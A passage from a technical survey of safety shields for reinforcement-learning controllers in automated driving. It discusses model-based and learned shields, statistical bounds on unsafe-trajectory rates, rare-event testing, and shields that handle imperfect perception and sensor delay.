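Reusing data can also invalidate a guarantee of this kind. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the set of states in which a system can remain safe for a given number of steps, combining confidence bounds for a learned model with a separate bound for grid error. Its basic guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance, and does not automatically carry over when the program uses the same data to search for the set and to update the shield.

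Suppose a program tries 20 candidate sets, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safer in the data than it is. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and a search for the largest safe set tends to select the sets whose safety the data overstate. A shield that keeps updating from its own data therefore needs a further argument or fresh data.

### Simulating the next few steps

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, use neither cells nor a table of probabilities. They train a *world model*, a neural network that condenses the agent's observations into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each action. Another part of the network predicts whether a state is unsafe. Their method, *latent shielding*, checks each proposed action in four steps:

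1. Simulate the proposed action in the world model, starting from the current situation.
2. Continue for a fixed number of steps with the actions the policy would choose.
3. Repeat this several times, because the model's predictions are partly random, and count the simulated runs that become unsafe.
4. If their share exceeds a threshold, try other actions until one leads to a safe run. If none does, choose an action at random.

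The count measures the risk of continuing with the current policy, not the failure probability. Like the Recovery RL critic, the shield can therefore block actions that would be harmless if the car drove more safely afterwards.

He and colleagues tested the method on a simple driving task. A car on a straight road must get close to the edge of a cliff as quickly as possible without going over. At each step the controls may stick and repeat the previous action. There is no other traffic, and a run lasts 20 steps. When the controls stuck half the time, the results were as follows:

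| Method | Violations per test run | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.54 | 157.6 |
| Latent shield | 0.18 | 91.8 |
| Shield with access to the real simulator | 0.22 | 80.4 |

A run can contain several violations, so the latent shield's unsafe-trajectory rate was at most 18%. When the controls stuck only 10% of the time, none of these three agents had any violations in testing, but the latent shield's agent had 58.2 violations during training. The world model must be trained on unsafe states before it can classify them correctly, and He and colleagues left the shield off for the first 60 runs because an untrained model mislabels states.

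They state that the method has no formal guarantee. One reason is that the shield relies on a small number of simulated runs. In the driving task, it simulates 10 and intervenes if more than 15% are unsafe, which means at least two. Even with a perfect world model, an action that leads to an unsafe run 20% of the time would pass this check 38% of the time.

### How many simulations, and how good a model

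Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many simulated runs such a shield needs. If the model is exact, the estimated failure probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs per decision.

A learned model adds an error that can grow with the number of steps. Let α be the largest difference between the modelled and real probabilities of any event in the next step. One can then pair simulated runs with real ones so that a pair separates at any given step with probability at most α, and therefore within *n* steps with probability at most *n*α. As long as the two runs stay together, either both fail or neither does, so the model's failure probability over *n* steps differs from the real one by at most *n*α.

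The true error can come close to this limit. Suppose a model leaves out a fatal event that has a probability of 0.001 at every step. Over 100 steps, the model predicts no failures, while the true failure probability is 9.5%, just under the 10% error that the bound allows.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, extend the result to learned models with continuous states. Their conditions amount to giving half of the permitted error to the model and half to the sampling. The one-step error must then be at most ε/(2n), and the number of runs rises fourfold to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². With 95% confidence and a look-ahead of 15 steps, the requirements are:

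| Permitted error ε | Runs with an exact model | Runs with a learned model | Largest one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,952 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 73,778 | 0.00033 |
| 0.00005 | 740 million | 3 billion | 0.0000017 |

The shield subtracts ε from its risk limit as a safety margin, so ε must be smaller than the limit. Bouton and colleagues used a risk limit of 0.0001 in their left-turn experiment. If the margin took up half of that limit, the car would have to simulate three billion runs before each action (last row), which no car could do.

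The accuracy of the model is an even harder requirement to meet. Goodall and Belardinelli give a sufficient number of observations for a model based on counts. With 1,000 states, four actions and a one-step error of 0.00033, their formula requires about 100 trillion trials of each action the policy might take in each state. This is far more than necessary in practice, because the formula allows for any of the 1,000 states to come next. For a neural world model, ordinary testing cannot establish the one-step error in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough, though an engineer would still have to identify those states.

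A shorter look-ahead accumulates less model error but misses collisions further ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore simulate a limited number of steps and use a safety critic to estimate the risk beyond them. This replaces some of the model error with the critic's approximation error, which the sampling result does not cover. When the shield rejects an action, a learned backup policy takes over, so the guarantee also depends on how well that policy has learned to avoid violations.

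### Tests of approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested the method on Atari games and then, in 2024, on simulated robots that navigate by camera among hazards. One of the robots is a small car, but the simulations include no traffic. In the robot tasks, the driving policy kept proposing the shortest path through a hazard, and the shield kept stopping the robot without leading it onto a safe path. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore gave the policy information about safety during training. In the simplest version, this information was a penalty based on predicted violations.

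The next table compares that version with an agent that uses the same kind of world model and a penalty for violations, but no shield:

| Task | Training steps | Violations with shield | Violations without | Reward with shield | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
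| Robot car | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The shield reduced the robot car's violations by 60% and its reward by 21%. These are totals for training, when the world model and the backup policy are still poor, so they do not measure the unsafe-trajectory rate of the finished system. But more than 11,000 violations in a million steps are too many to train a real car this way. In a longer test of 10 million steps on the easier course, the version with the simple penalty became unstable. The two versions with more elaborate penalties were more stable, with 17,049 and 18,320 violations, compared with 46,153 without a shield.

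## Measuring the rate of unsafe trajectories and tracing its cause

An engineer measures the unsafe-trajectory rate of a finished system by freezing the policy and the shield, simulating many new runs and counting those that reach a forbidden state. This rate does not include violations during training. To find out whether the grid, the network, the traffic model or the sensors caused the failures, the engineer has to repeat the test, changing one part at a time.

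### Fixing the test conditions

An unsafe-trajectory rate means little without the policy, the scenarios, the run length and the definition of an unsafe run. If a car has a 0.005% risk of crashing at each step, about 0.1% of its 20-step runs and 0.5% of its 100-step runs are unsafe. Adding an equal number of runs through an empty junction would roughly halve either rate.

Defining "unsafe" is harder than it looks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an analysis of the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs. The analysis found that its scoring counted many failures that were not the tested car's fault and missed some accidents that could happen on real roads. For a shield, it makes sense to count every collision and report separately those the car could not have prevented.

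A car that never moves causes few collisions, so the test should also measure how many runs reach the goal and how long they take.

Measures of driving quality can mislead when runs end early. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) used a racing simulator in which one score depends on how long the car has a wheel on the edge of the track. They point out that a car without a shield can do well on this score by driving off the track quickly, because that ends the run.

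The engineer should also count how often the shield intervenes. If it never does, the runs test only the policy, and if it does at almost every step, most of the car's actions are the shield's replacements.

### What zero collisions prove

Suppose *n* independent runs all end safely. If the true unsafe-trajectory rate were *p*, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 0.05:

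p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the approximation becomes 4.6/n. These are the bounds in unsafe runs per million:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,991 | 4,595 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 153 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Bouton and colleagues had 10,000 clean runs per scenario with their shield. At 95% confidence, the rate of unsafe trajectories could still be as high as 300 per million, three times what their requirement of 0.9999 allows. A car with twice the permitted rate would have a 14% chance of passing such a test. Supporting 0.9999 in each scenario would have taken about 30,000 clean runs per scenario. Their trained cars completed 30,000 across all three scenarios, which is just enough to support 0.9999 for the average of the three rates.

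Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with a million runs each and report 99% confidence intervals. By the formula, a million clean runs support a safety probability of at least 99.9995%. They report exactly this figure for car following, the voltage converter and an oil pump, but 99.9999% for the bouncing ball. Supporting the higher figure at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million clean runs, and one million gives only 63% confidence. The paper does not explain the difference. Unless the ball had more runs than the text states, 99.9995% is the correct figure for it too.

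Brorholt and colleagues tested the trained agents in the same paper on far fewer runs. They repeated the training ten times and tested each resulting agent on 1,000 runs. If an agent has no unsafe runs in 1,000, we can conclude only that its rate of unsafe runs is below 0.3%.

These bounds require independent runs drawn from the stated scenarios. If a deterministic simulator replays 500 recorded scenes 20 times each, that counts as 500 tests, not 10,000. The engineer must also fix the number of runs in advance. If a collision leads to a repair, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier clean runs tested a different shield. A plan that tolerates one collision needs about 47,400 runs to support a collision-free rate of at least 0.9999 at 95% confidence.

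Showing that a shield helps can take fewer runs than showing that it is safe. In the 2,000 traffic scenarios of Kochdumper and colleagues, the policy crashed ten times without the shield and never with it. If the shield made no difference, all ten crashes would happen without the shield in only about one in 1,000 such tests. This is strong evidence that the shield prevents collisions, although the crash rate with the shield could still be as high as 0.15%.

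Comparing two good shields takes more data. An engineer needs about 23,500 independent runs of each shield to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between unsafe-trajectory rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Testing both shields in the same simulated traffic can reduce this number, because differences in traffic then no longer add random variation to the comparison.

### Choosing policies that test the shield

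A cautious policy hardly tests the shield and can hide its mistakes, so the test should include a policy that picks at random among the permitted actions, as Bouton and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues did. If the random policy crashes more often than the limit for the run allows, either the shield permits too much or its fallback is not strict enough.

Heck and colleagues provide a good example of how much the choice of policy matters. They tested the relative rule that permits a fixed margin of extra risk with three agents: one that seeks reward, one trained to be cautious and one that acts at random. With a limit of 5% for the whole run, the agents failed with these probabilities:

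| Agent | Drone, larger map | Power management |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Cautious | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Random | 10.1% | 13.1% |

On the drone map, only the random agent exceeds the limit, so an engineer who tested the shield with only the other two would have approved it. In the power-management task, all three agents exceed the limit. The reward-seeking agent is by far the most dangerous there because it looks for the risky actions that the random agent takes only occasionally.

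A random driver also tends to be slow. The four accelerations in the left-turn experiment average −1 m/s², so a car that picks evenly among them usually brakes to a standstill. Chen and colleagues had this problem on their race track, where they used a random driver to choose a 4.2 m safety margin for a shield computed in advance. That driver averaged about 12 km/h. When a trained policy learned to drive faster under the same shield, the shield could no longer keep the car safe. Its emergency action was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the centre of the track, which made the car lose its grip and spin at higher speeds.

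For a finite model, an engineer can calculate the highest rate of unsafe trajectories that any policy could cause under the shield. To do this, value iteration takes the maximum over the permitted actions instead of the minimum over all actions. In a continuous simulator, the nearest equivalent is to train a policy that is rewarded for crashing despite the shield. Finding no crashes this way does not prove that the shield is safe, but any crash found reveals an error that another policy might also learn to exploit.

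### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an engineer has a grid shield for a left turn and a neural network trained to copy it. The same policy drives in every test, and each test has 100,000 runs. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Test | Unsafe runs, grid shield | Unsafe runs, learned shield |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model from which the grid shield was computed | 4 | – |
| Continuous simulation, same traffic rules | 31 | 85 |
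| Same, but some drivers do not yield | 190 | 230 |
| Same traffic rules, but noisy sensors | 60 | 210 |
| Non-yielding drivers and noisy sensors | 420 | 560 |

In the finite model, the car moves between cells with exactly the probabilities that the shield assumes, so discretisation error and model error cannot occur. The four unsafe runs therefore come from risks that the limit permits. The engineer can also calculate the rate of unsafe runs exactly. If the simulated rate differs from the calculated one by more than chance would explain, there is a programming mistake.

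The continuous simulation uses the same traffic rules but lets the car and the other road users take any position and speed. The 27 additional unsafe runs are therefore due to discretisation. The engineer can confirm this by halving the cell size and checking whether the number falls. If it doesn't, the cause may be the time step or transitions that the program missed when it sampled each cell.

Replacing the table with the network adds another 54 unsafe runs, which are due to approximation error. This subtraction works only because the network copies the table, including its discretisation error. A network trained directly on continuous driving doesn't have that error, so its 85 unsafe runs would need a different baseline, such as the finest grid the engineer can compute. The decision tree in *Uppaal Coshy* doesn't need this test because it merges neighbouring cells that permit the same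 actions, so it should match the table in every state.

Changing the traffic adds about as many unsafe runs with the network as with the grid, because both shields rely on the same wrong assumption about yielding. Sensor noise adds more unsafe runs with the network than with the grid, which suggests that the network's output changes sharply with small changes in the input. The two changes together cause more unsafe runs than the sum of their separate effects. With the grid shield, they add 159 and 29 unsafe runs separately but 389 together. An engineer who tested each change only once, adding them in a fixed order, would attribute most of the interaction to the second.

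Small differences may be due to chance. For example, if the number of unsafe runs had risen from 31 to 40 when the cell size was halved, chance could easily explain the increase.

The policy can also bias this comparison. A policy trained under the grid shield has learned what that shield permits, and it may do worse with the network even if the network is an equally good shield. The engineer can avoid this by using a policy trained without either shield, or by training one policy under each shield and testing all four combinations of policy and shield.

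Some published experiments follow parts of this sequence. In their 2026 study of adaptive shields, Brorholt and colleagues compared their shield with an "oracle" computed by the same method from the true probabilities, to isolate the error in a learned traffic model. Ferlez and colleagues first tested their steering shield in the setting where they had trained the policies. They then shifted the obstacles at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and the car still hit almost none. Finally, on a different track, the shielded policies hit no obstacles and completed 97% to 98% of the track. This is good evidence that the shield does not depend on one layout, but the experiments did not include moving traffic.

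In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) tested a method that learns the clearance from a single obstacle and takes the lowest of these clearances when there are several. When they replaced the learned clearances with exact ones, the car still collided in 1.3% of runs among obstacles that form dead ends, so better training could not have prevented these collisions. They happened because the car could avoid each obstacle separately but not all of them together, which is the same weakness as in separate tables for a vehicle and a pedestrian.

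### Separating a wrong verdict from a bad manoeuvre

A learned shield can fail even when its prediction is right, because the controller must also carry out the safe manoeuvre. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) counts a false positive when the network predicts safety and the run fails, and a false negative when it predicts failure and the run succeeds. The paper attributes the false positives in one of its tests to flaws in the controller over a long run rather than to a severely over-optimistic network.

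Jang and Xiao found a similar gap with DeepReach, which trains a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Once the networks had trained for 10 to 48 minutes on each arrangement of obstacles, a comparison with a grid solution no longer found any unsafe states labelled safe. Yet 0.2% to 0.7% of runs that began in states labelled safe and followed the network's own controller ended in a collision. The controller may have steered badly, or some states may have been unsafe by a margin too small for the comparison to detect. Running the grid solution's controller from the same states would help distinguish between these causes.

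Replaying single failures can narrow down the cause. A simulator reproduces a run exactly when given the same random numbers, so the engineer can trace the run back to the last state from which the car could still have avoided the collision. If the shield permitted a fatal action there that a much finer grid would have blocked, the cells are too large. If the shield blocked every action, the fallback failed. If even the finer grid would have permitted the action, either the traffic did something the model treats as impossible or unlikely, or the collision was one of those the risk limit allows.

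### Grid and learned shields on the same task

A clean comparison would give a grid shield and a learned shield the same policy, sensors, car model and safety margin, and test them among other road users. There seems to be no such published comparison. Goodall and Belardinelli's tests on Mini Pacman use a similar method but don't involve driving.

Jang and Xiao compared seven learned methods, including their own, with a grid solution for a simple car that steers among stationary round obstacles. Each network had to handle new arrangements of obstacles without further training. They measured how many of the truly safe states it recognised, and how often the car crashed when it started in a state the network considered safe and followed the network's controller. These are the results for nine kinds of arrangement:

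| Method | Safe states recognised | Highest collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| ORN-CBF | 98.8–100% | 2.7% |
| OCR | 99.2–100% | 1.1% |
| Combining single obstacles | 98.5–99.8% | 1.1% |
| HJRNO | 98.0–99.8% | 14.6% |
| PCR+ExactBC | 94.4–99.9% | 0.6% |
| certFNO | 59.3–95.1% | 1.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 96.7–99.9% | 0% |

HJRNO recognised at least 98% of the safe states in every kind of arrangement and still had the highest collision rate, so the share of safe states a model recognises is a poor predictor of its collision rate. In seven of the nine kinds, by contrast, certFNO labelled no unsafe state as safe, but it also rejected up to 31% of the safe states.

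Jang and Xiao trained their own network to label as many states safe as possible, with a penalty wherever its values broke a condition that keeps them below the true clearance. This training does not prove that the values stay below it, and the network failed in some of three kinds of more crowded arrangement, where it has to merge nearby obstacles into larger ones. Jang and Xiao also retrained the competing methods themselves and had to convert the input for some arrangements.

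The grid solver took 53 to 248 milliseconds for each new arrangement, while preparing the network took 0.03 to 10 milliseconds, so the grid is slower but still usable for a car with only three state variables. The study used the grid solution as ground truth and therefore did not measure the grid's own discretisation error.

Chen and colleagues compared a computed and a learned shield on a simulated 3.8 km race track. They obtained the computed shield by dynamic programming, the approach behind grid shields, from a simplified car model with four state variables. The learned shield used a network that estimates clearance from the edge of the track. Averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the distance, were:

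| Shield on the trained policy | Safety margin | Share of lap completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% ± 39 | 48 km/h |
| Computed | 3.0 m | 26% ± 11 | 50 km/h |
| Computed | 4.2 m | 49% ± 42 | 34 km/h |
| Learned | 3.0 m | 80% ± 23 | 53 km/h |

The learned shield did best even though it received only a camera image and the speed, while the computed shield also had the car's exact position and heading. But the computed shield relied on a car model that ignores tyre grip, whereas the learned one was trained in the simulator itself. The result is therefore mainly evidence of model error in the computed shield, and it does not show that networks are more accurate than grids. Results also varied too much between training runs to be sure that the learned shield outperforms the wider-margin computed shield. The average share of a lap completed does not measure the rate of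 unsafe trajectories, since a car that averages 80% might still fail to finish most of its laps.

In a cleaner test of learning methods from the same paper, Chen and colleagues gave several safety critics the same recorded actions in two small problems with known solutions, one involving a car that can only steer. The critic that learned clearances ranked safe states above unsafe ones almost perfectly. Two critics that learned from failures alone did worse, especially on the car problem. However, the clearance critic had more information to learn from, because it also received a distance measurement at every step.

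Only a few studies vary the size of the approximation. Brorholt and colleagues varied the cell size, as described earlier. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a safety filter from recorded data, varied the size of the network for a ground vehicle avoiding collisions. The safety rate was 98.3% with two layers of 256 neurons, 97.0% with two layers of 64, and 96.8% with four layers of 48. The paper describes this drop as small, but the unsafe rate rises from 1.7% to 3.2%. Since the difference is about as large as the reported variation in the results, it is only weak evidence that the smaller networks are less safe.

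Collision rates from separate papers cannot show how the choice between a grid and another method affects safety. Bouton et al. and Kochdumper et al. both report zero collisions with their shields. The 95% upper bounds on the collision rate are 0.03% for each of Bouton et al.'s left-turn scenarios and 0.15% for Kochdumper et al.'s traffic scenarios, but this fivefold difference comes entirely from the number of runs. The studies also differ in their policies, traffic and run lengths, any of which could change the collision rate more than the choice of method.

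### Testing very small rates

Plain simulation becomes impractical when failures are very rare. An engineer would need 2.4 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more than once per 800,000 km, the human rate mentioned at the start. Rare-event methods need far fewer runs because they sample dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

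*Importance sampling* makes rare events more common in the simulator and gives each run a weight to compensate. Suppose a car crashes only if a pedestrian steps out (probability 0.001) and the road is slippery (probability 0.01). The crash rate is then 0.00001. If the simulator makes each event happen half the time, a quarter of the runs end in a crash, and each crash receives the weight

(0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004.

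About 250 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00004/1,000 = 0.00001, with a typical error of about 5%. Plain simulation would need about 33 million runs for the same accuracy.

The weights cannot correct for events the simulator never produces. If cyclists also cause crashes but the altered traffic contains no cyclists, the estimate is too low, however many runs there are. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), which tests the method on simulated racing, warns of this kind of failure. A few runs with very large weights can also dominate the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples.

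*Importance splitting* and *subset simulation* divide a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. Suppose one run in 20 brings the car within 3 m of another road user, one in 50 of those brings it within 1 m, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.00001 per run. The simulator restarts many copies from the runs that have reached each step, so the whole chain doesn't have to happen by chance in a single run.

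This works well only if the steps measure real progress towards a crash. A car 3 m from a pedestrian who is walking away may be safer than one 10 m from a pedestrian about to step out. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which the danger depends on when certain events happen, by including this timing in the measure.

*From Research to Practice* (2026) reviewed testing methods with people who work on automated driving. One method learns a distribution of scenarios from real traffic and uses subset simulation to generate increasingly dangerous ones. The practitioners already used similar techniques, but said that scenarios with many variables limit these techniques.

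Finding failures is easier than estimating their rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial driving system for trucks. In the test, another vehicle cuts in on a motorway while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Both methods found failures where plain simulation found none. The paper used principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns of variation in data, to identify the kinds of sensor error that preceded the failures. Designers of a shield could use such a pattern to decide which sensor errors to add to its model.

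## Running a shield in a vehicle

Most of the shields described so far take as input the exact positions of the car and everyone around it. A real car has only sensor readings, which are slightly out of date, leave out whatever is behind a building, and may be wrong. So the shield has to choose an action that is safe in every situation the readings allow, or at least in the likely ones.

### Turning a reading into a set of states

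*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to calibrate a learned safety value, to calibrate a network that estimates the state from a camera image. The network scores every possible state. Suppose an engineer has 99 test images with known states, and finds the highest threshold that the true state's score reaches in at least 95 of them. For a new image, the program keeps every state whose score reaches that threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the test images, this set contains the true state with at least 95% probability.

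The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. Suppose the car approaches the stationary lorry at 10 m/s and the camera shows only that the gap is between 18 and 24 m. Holding speed needs 22.5 m, so the shield blocks it, but braking at 2 m/s² needs only 17 m, so the shield permits it. If the set also includes a gap of 12 m, even hard braking is unsafe and the shield permits no action. Scarbro and colleagues call this situation *stuck*.

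A car may have no action that is safe in every state it might be in, even if each of those states has a safe action. For example, if it is too late to brake and the network's output is consistent with a cyclist being slightly to the left or slightly to the right, steering right is safe only if the cyclist is on the left, and steering left only if the cyclist is on the right.

The test used a small simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network chose among 15 combinations of position and heading, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. At 95% it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

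The 95% chance that a set contains the true state applies to a single image. If errors are independent, the chance that every set in a 20-step run contains the true state is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Not every miss causes a crash, but a car makes far more than 20 decisions on a journey.

As with the calibrated safe sets described earlier, the coverage also depends on how often each situation occurs. If the sets are usually wrong for pedestrians more than 30 m away, for example, coverage will be lower for a policy that encounters such pedestrians more often than they appear in the test images. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting new test images while the shield is running, recalibrating, and repeating. They leave a safety proof for imperfect perception to future work.

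### Keeping a belief about the state

A conformal set does not distinguish likely states from barely possible ones, and it does not use earlier images. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps more of this information. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives readings instead of states. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and reading.

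To update the belief, the shield needs the probability of each reading in each state. Scarbro and Mangal estimate these probabilities from labelled images and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each one, as other researchers did for traffic models. The result is an interval POMDP, in which the shield has a range of beliefs instead of one because the probabilities are uncertain.

The numbers from their worked example fit a pedestrian at the kerb. Before the next image, the probability that the pedestrian is standing still is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "standing". It gives this report for 70% to 90% of pedestrians who are standing and for 20% to 40% of those who are stepping out. The lowest probability consistent with these figures is

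(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If driving on is safe only when the pedestrian is standing, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate 0.73 and let the car drive on.

Tracking the exact range is impractical because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with time. The program instead stores a lower and an upper bound for each state's probability. These bounds contain every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the shield can be more cautious than necessary.

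Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a taxiing problem that used perception errors from earlier research on aircraft. Each shield had 200 runs of 20 steps. These are the results at the setting that gave each shield the fewest failures:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, no intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
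| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Bounds on all possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The bounds led to fewer failures than a single belief but did no better than the sample, since the last two rows differ by only two failures. The results slightly overstate every shield's performance because Scarbro and Mangal chose the best of nine thresholds using the same 200 runs.

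On the perception data from the robot study, the conformal shield avoided failures mainly by getting stuck. At their safest settings, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield with bounds failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the settings that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and the single-belief shield 38%.

No shield in these taxiing tests is close to reliable enough for a car. Perception seems to be the main obstacle. In a pole-balancing task where each reading almost identified the state, every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs. In a grid world with 50 states and only three possible readings, the shield with bounds failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80%.

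The formal guarantee is weak too. If each permitted action is safe with probability β, and a safe action never leads out of the safe states, the probability of staying safe for *H* steps is at least β^*H*. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, that is 36%, though the shield avoided failure in 66% of the taxiing runs at this setting. A guarantee of 99.99% over 100 decisions would require a β of about 0.999999. Showing that a camera is this reliable would take an enormous number of labelled images.

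Unlike the conformal sets, the intervals describe the readings from each state separately, so they stay valid if a new policy visits some states more often. In the earlier example, the error rates for distant pedestrians would have their own intervals, which would hold however often the car met them. But fog changes the error rates themselves, and intervals computed from clear-weather images do not account for that.

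Neither study followed a run beyond the moment the agent got stuck. A slowly taxiing aircraft can often stop and take another picture. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so on a road, some of the runs counted as stuck might have ended in a collision.

### Road users behind a building

When a building hides a side street, even a better camera can't show what is there, so the shield has to account for road users who might be. Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, place an imaginary vehicle at the start of the nearest hidden stretch of road. It is stationary but could accelerate towards the junction at any moment. As the car approaches and more of the side street becomes visible, the imaginary vehicle's assumed position moves back.

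They call a stationary hidden vehicle the worst case, but a moving one would be worse. Suppose the hidden stretch starts 15 m from the point where the two paths cross, and the car needs 2 seconds to clear that point. A stationary vehicle that accelerates at 3 m/s² takes 3.2 seconds to get there, so the car can go. A vehicle that emerges at 10 m/s takes 1.5 seconds, so the same decision leads to a collision.

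The shield brakes at 7 m/s² if the other road user has priority and the distance to the crossing point exceeds the stopping distance by less than a set margin. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 7.1 m, so with a margin of 1 m the shield brakes between 8.1 and 7.1 m from the crossing point.

If another vehicle first appears when the car is 6 m from the crossing point, the car can no longer stop in time, and under the stated rule the shield does nothing. The rule prevents the shield from stopping the car in the middle of the junction, but braking would have cut the car's speed at the crossing point from 10 to 4 m/s.

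Haritz and colleagues tested six drivers in randomly generated towns, each with 30 to 120 other cars and as many pedestrians. A run lasted two minutes unless the car crashed. They report collisions divided by average speed, from which one can work out the approximate number of collisions in 1,000 runs:

| Driver | Shield | Average speed (apparently km/h) | Collisions | Acceleration relative to speed |
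|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | No | 24.2 | 121 | 0.024 |
| Same rule, creeping at blind junctions | No | 21.0 | 51 | 0.032 |
| Accelerates up to 50 km/h, never brakes | Yes | 23.0 | 3 | 0.055 |
| Car-following rule | Yes | 23.0 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Learned policy, trained on large road networks | Yes | 19.8 | 2 | 0.018 |
| Learned policy, trained on a small road network | Yes | 20.1 | 1 | 0.022 |

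The third row is the best evidence for the shield. That driver leaves all the braking to the shield, yet it had about 3 collisions, compared with 121 and 51 for the drivers without a shield.

The differences among the four shielded drivers mean little. Haritz and colleagues report that the better learned policy has a 50.5% lower collision rate than the other, but this is the difference between one collision and two. They attribute the learned policies' few collisions to other vehicles. At 20 km/h, 1,000 runs cover only about 670 km, far too little to compare with human drivers. They did not test a learned policy without the shield, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed to safety.

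The simulated car receives the speeds, distances and upcoming turns of visible road users. Haritz and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would have to predict the turns and would probably need both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

### Acting on old information

The car keeps moving while it processes an image. At 15 m/s, it travels 3 m in 0.2 seconds. Suppose the sensors report that the lorry is 30 m away. The car needs 28.1 m to stop, so a shield that ignores the delay lets it wait until this moment to brake. But the true gap is already 27 m, and the car hits the lorry at 3 m/s. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 3 m before it starts to slow.

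The shield can correct for its own car's movement because it has a record of the commands the car has carried out since the reading, but it has no such record for other people. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 0.4 m of the reported position after 0.2 seconds, and anywhere within 3 m after 1.5 seconds.

The delay-aware shield of Cano Córdoba stores the last observed state and the commands sent since then, works out every state the car could be in now, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. To compute the shield for a delay of three steps, the program first solves the problem with no delay, then with delays of one, two and three steps. If the car cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the program can discard that state early.

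Forgetting commands makes the problem harder. Cano Córdoba proves that a car that has forgotten n commands must stay more than n steps away from an unavoidable collision, because otherwise those commands might already have made a collision unavoidable.

The shield also needs a way to choose among safe replacement actions. Cano Córdoba compares two ways to score the resulting states. *Robustness* is the smallest number of steps that could lead to danger, and *controllability* is the longest delay with which the car could still stay safe. In theory either can be high while the other is low, but in experiments the two usually led to the same action. The driving tests used robustness because it takes less computation.

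One experiment measured the cost of delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasure and must avoid a child who chases it. With the robustness measure, these were the averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

| Delay | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

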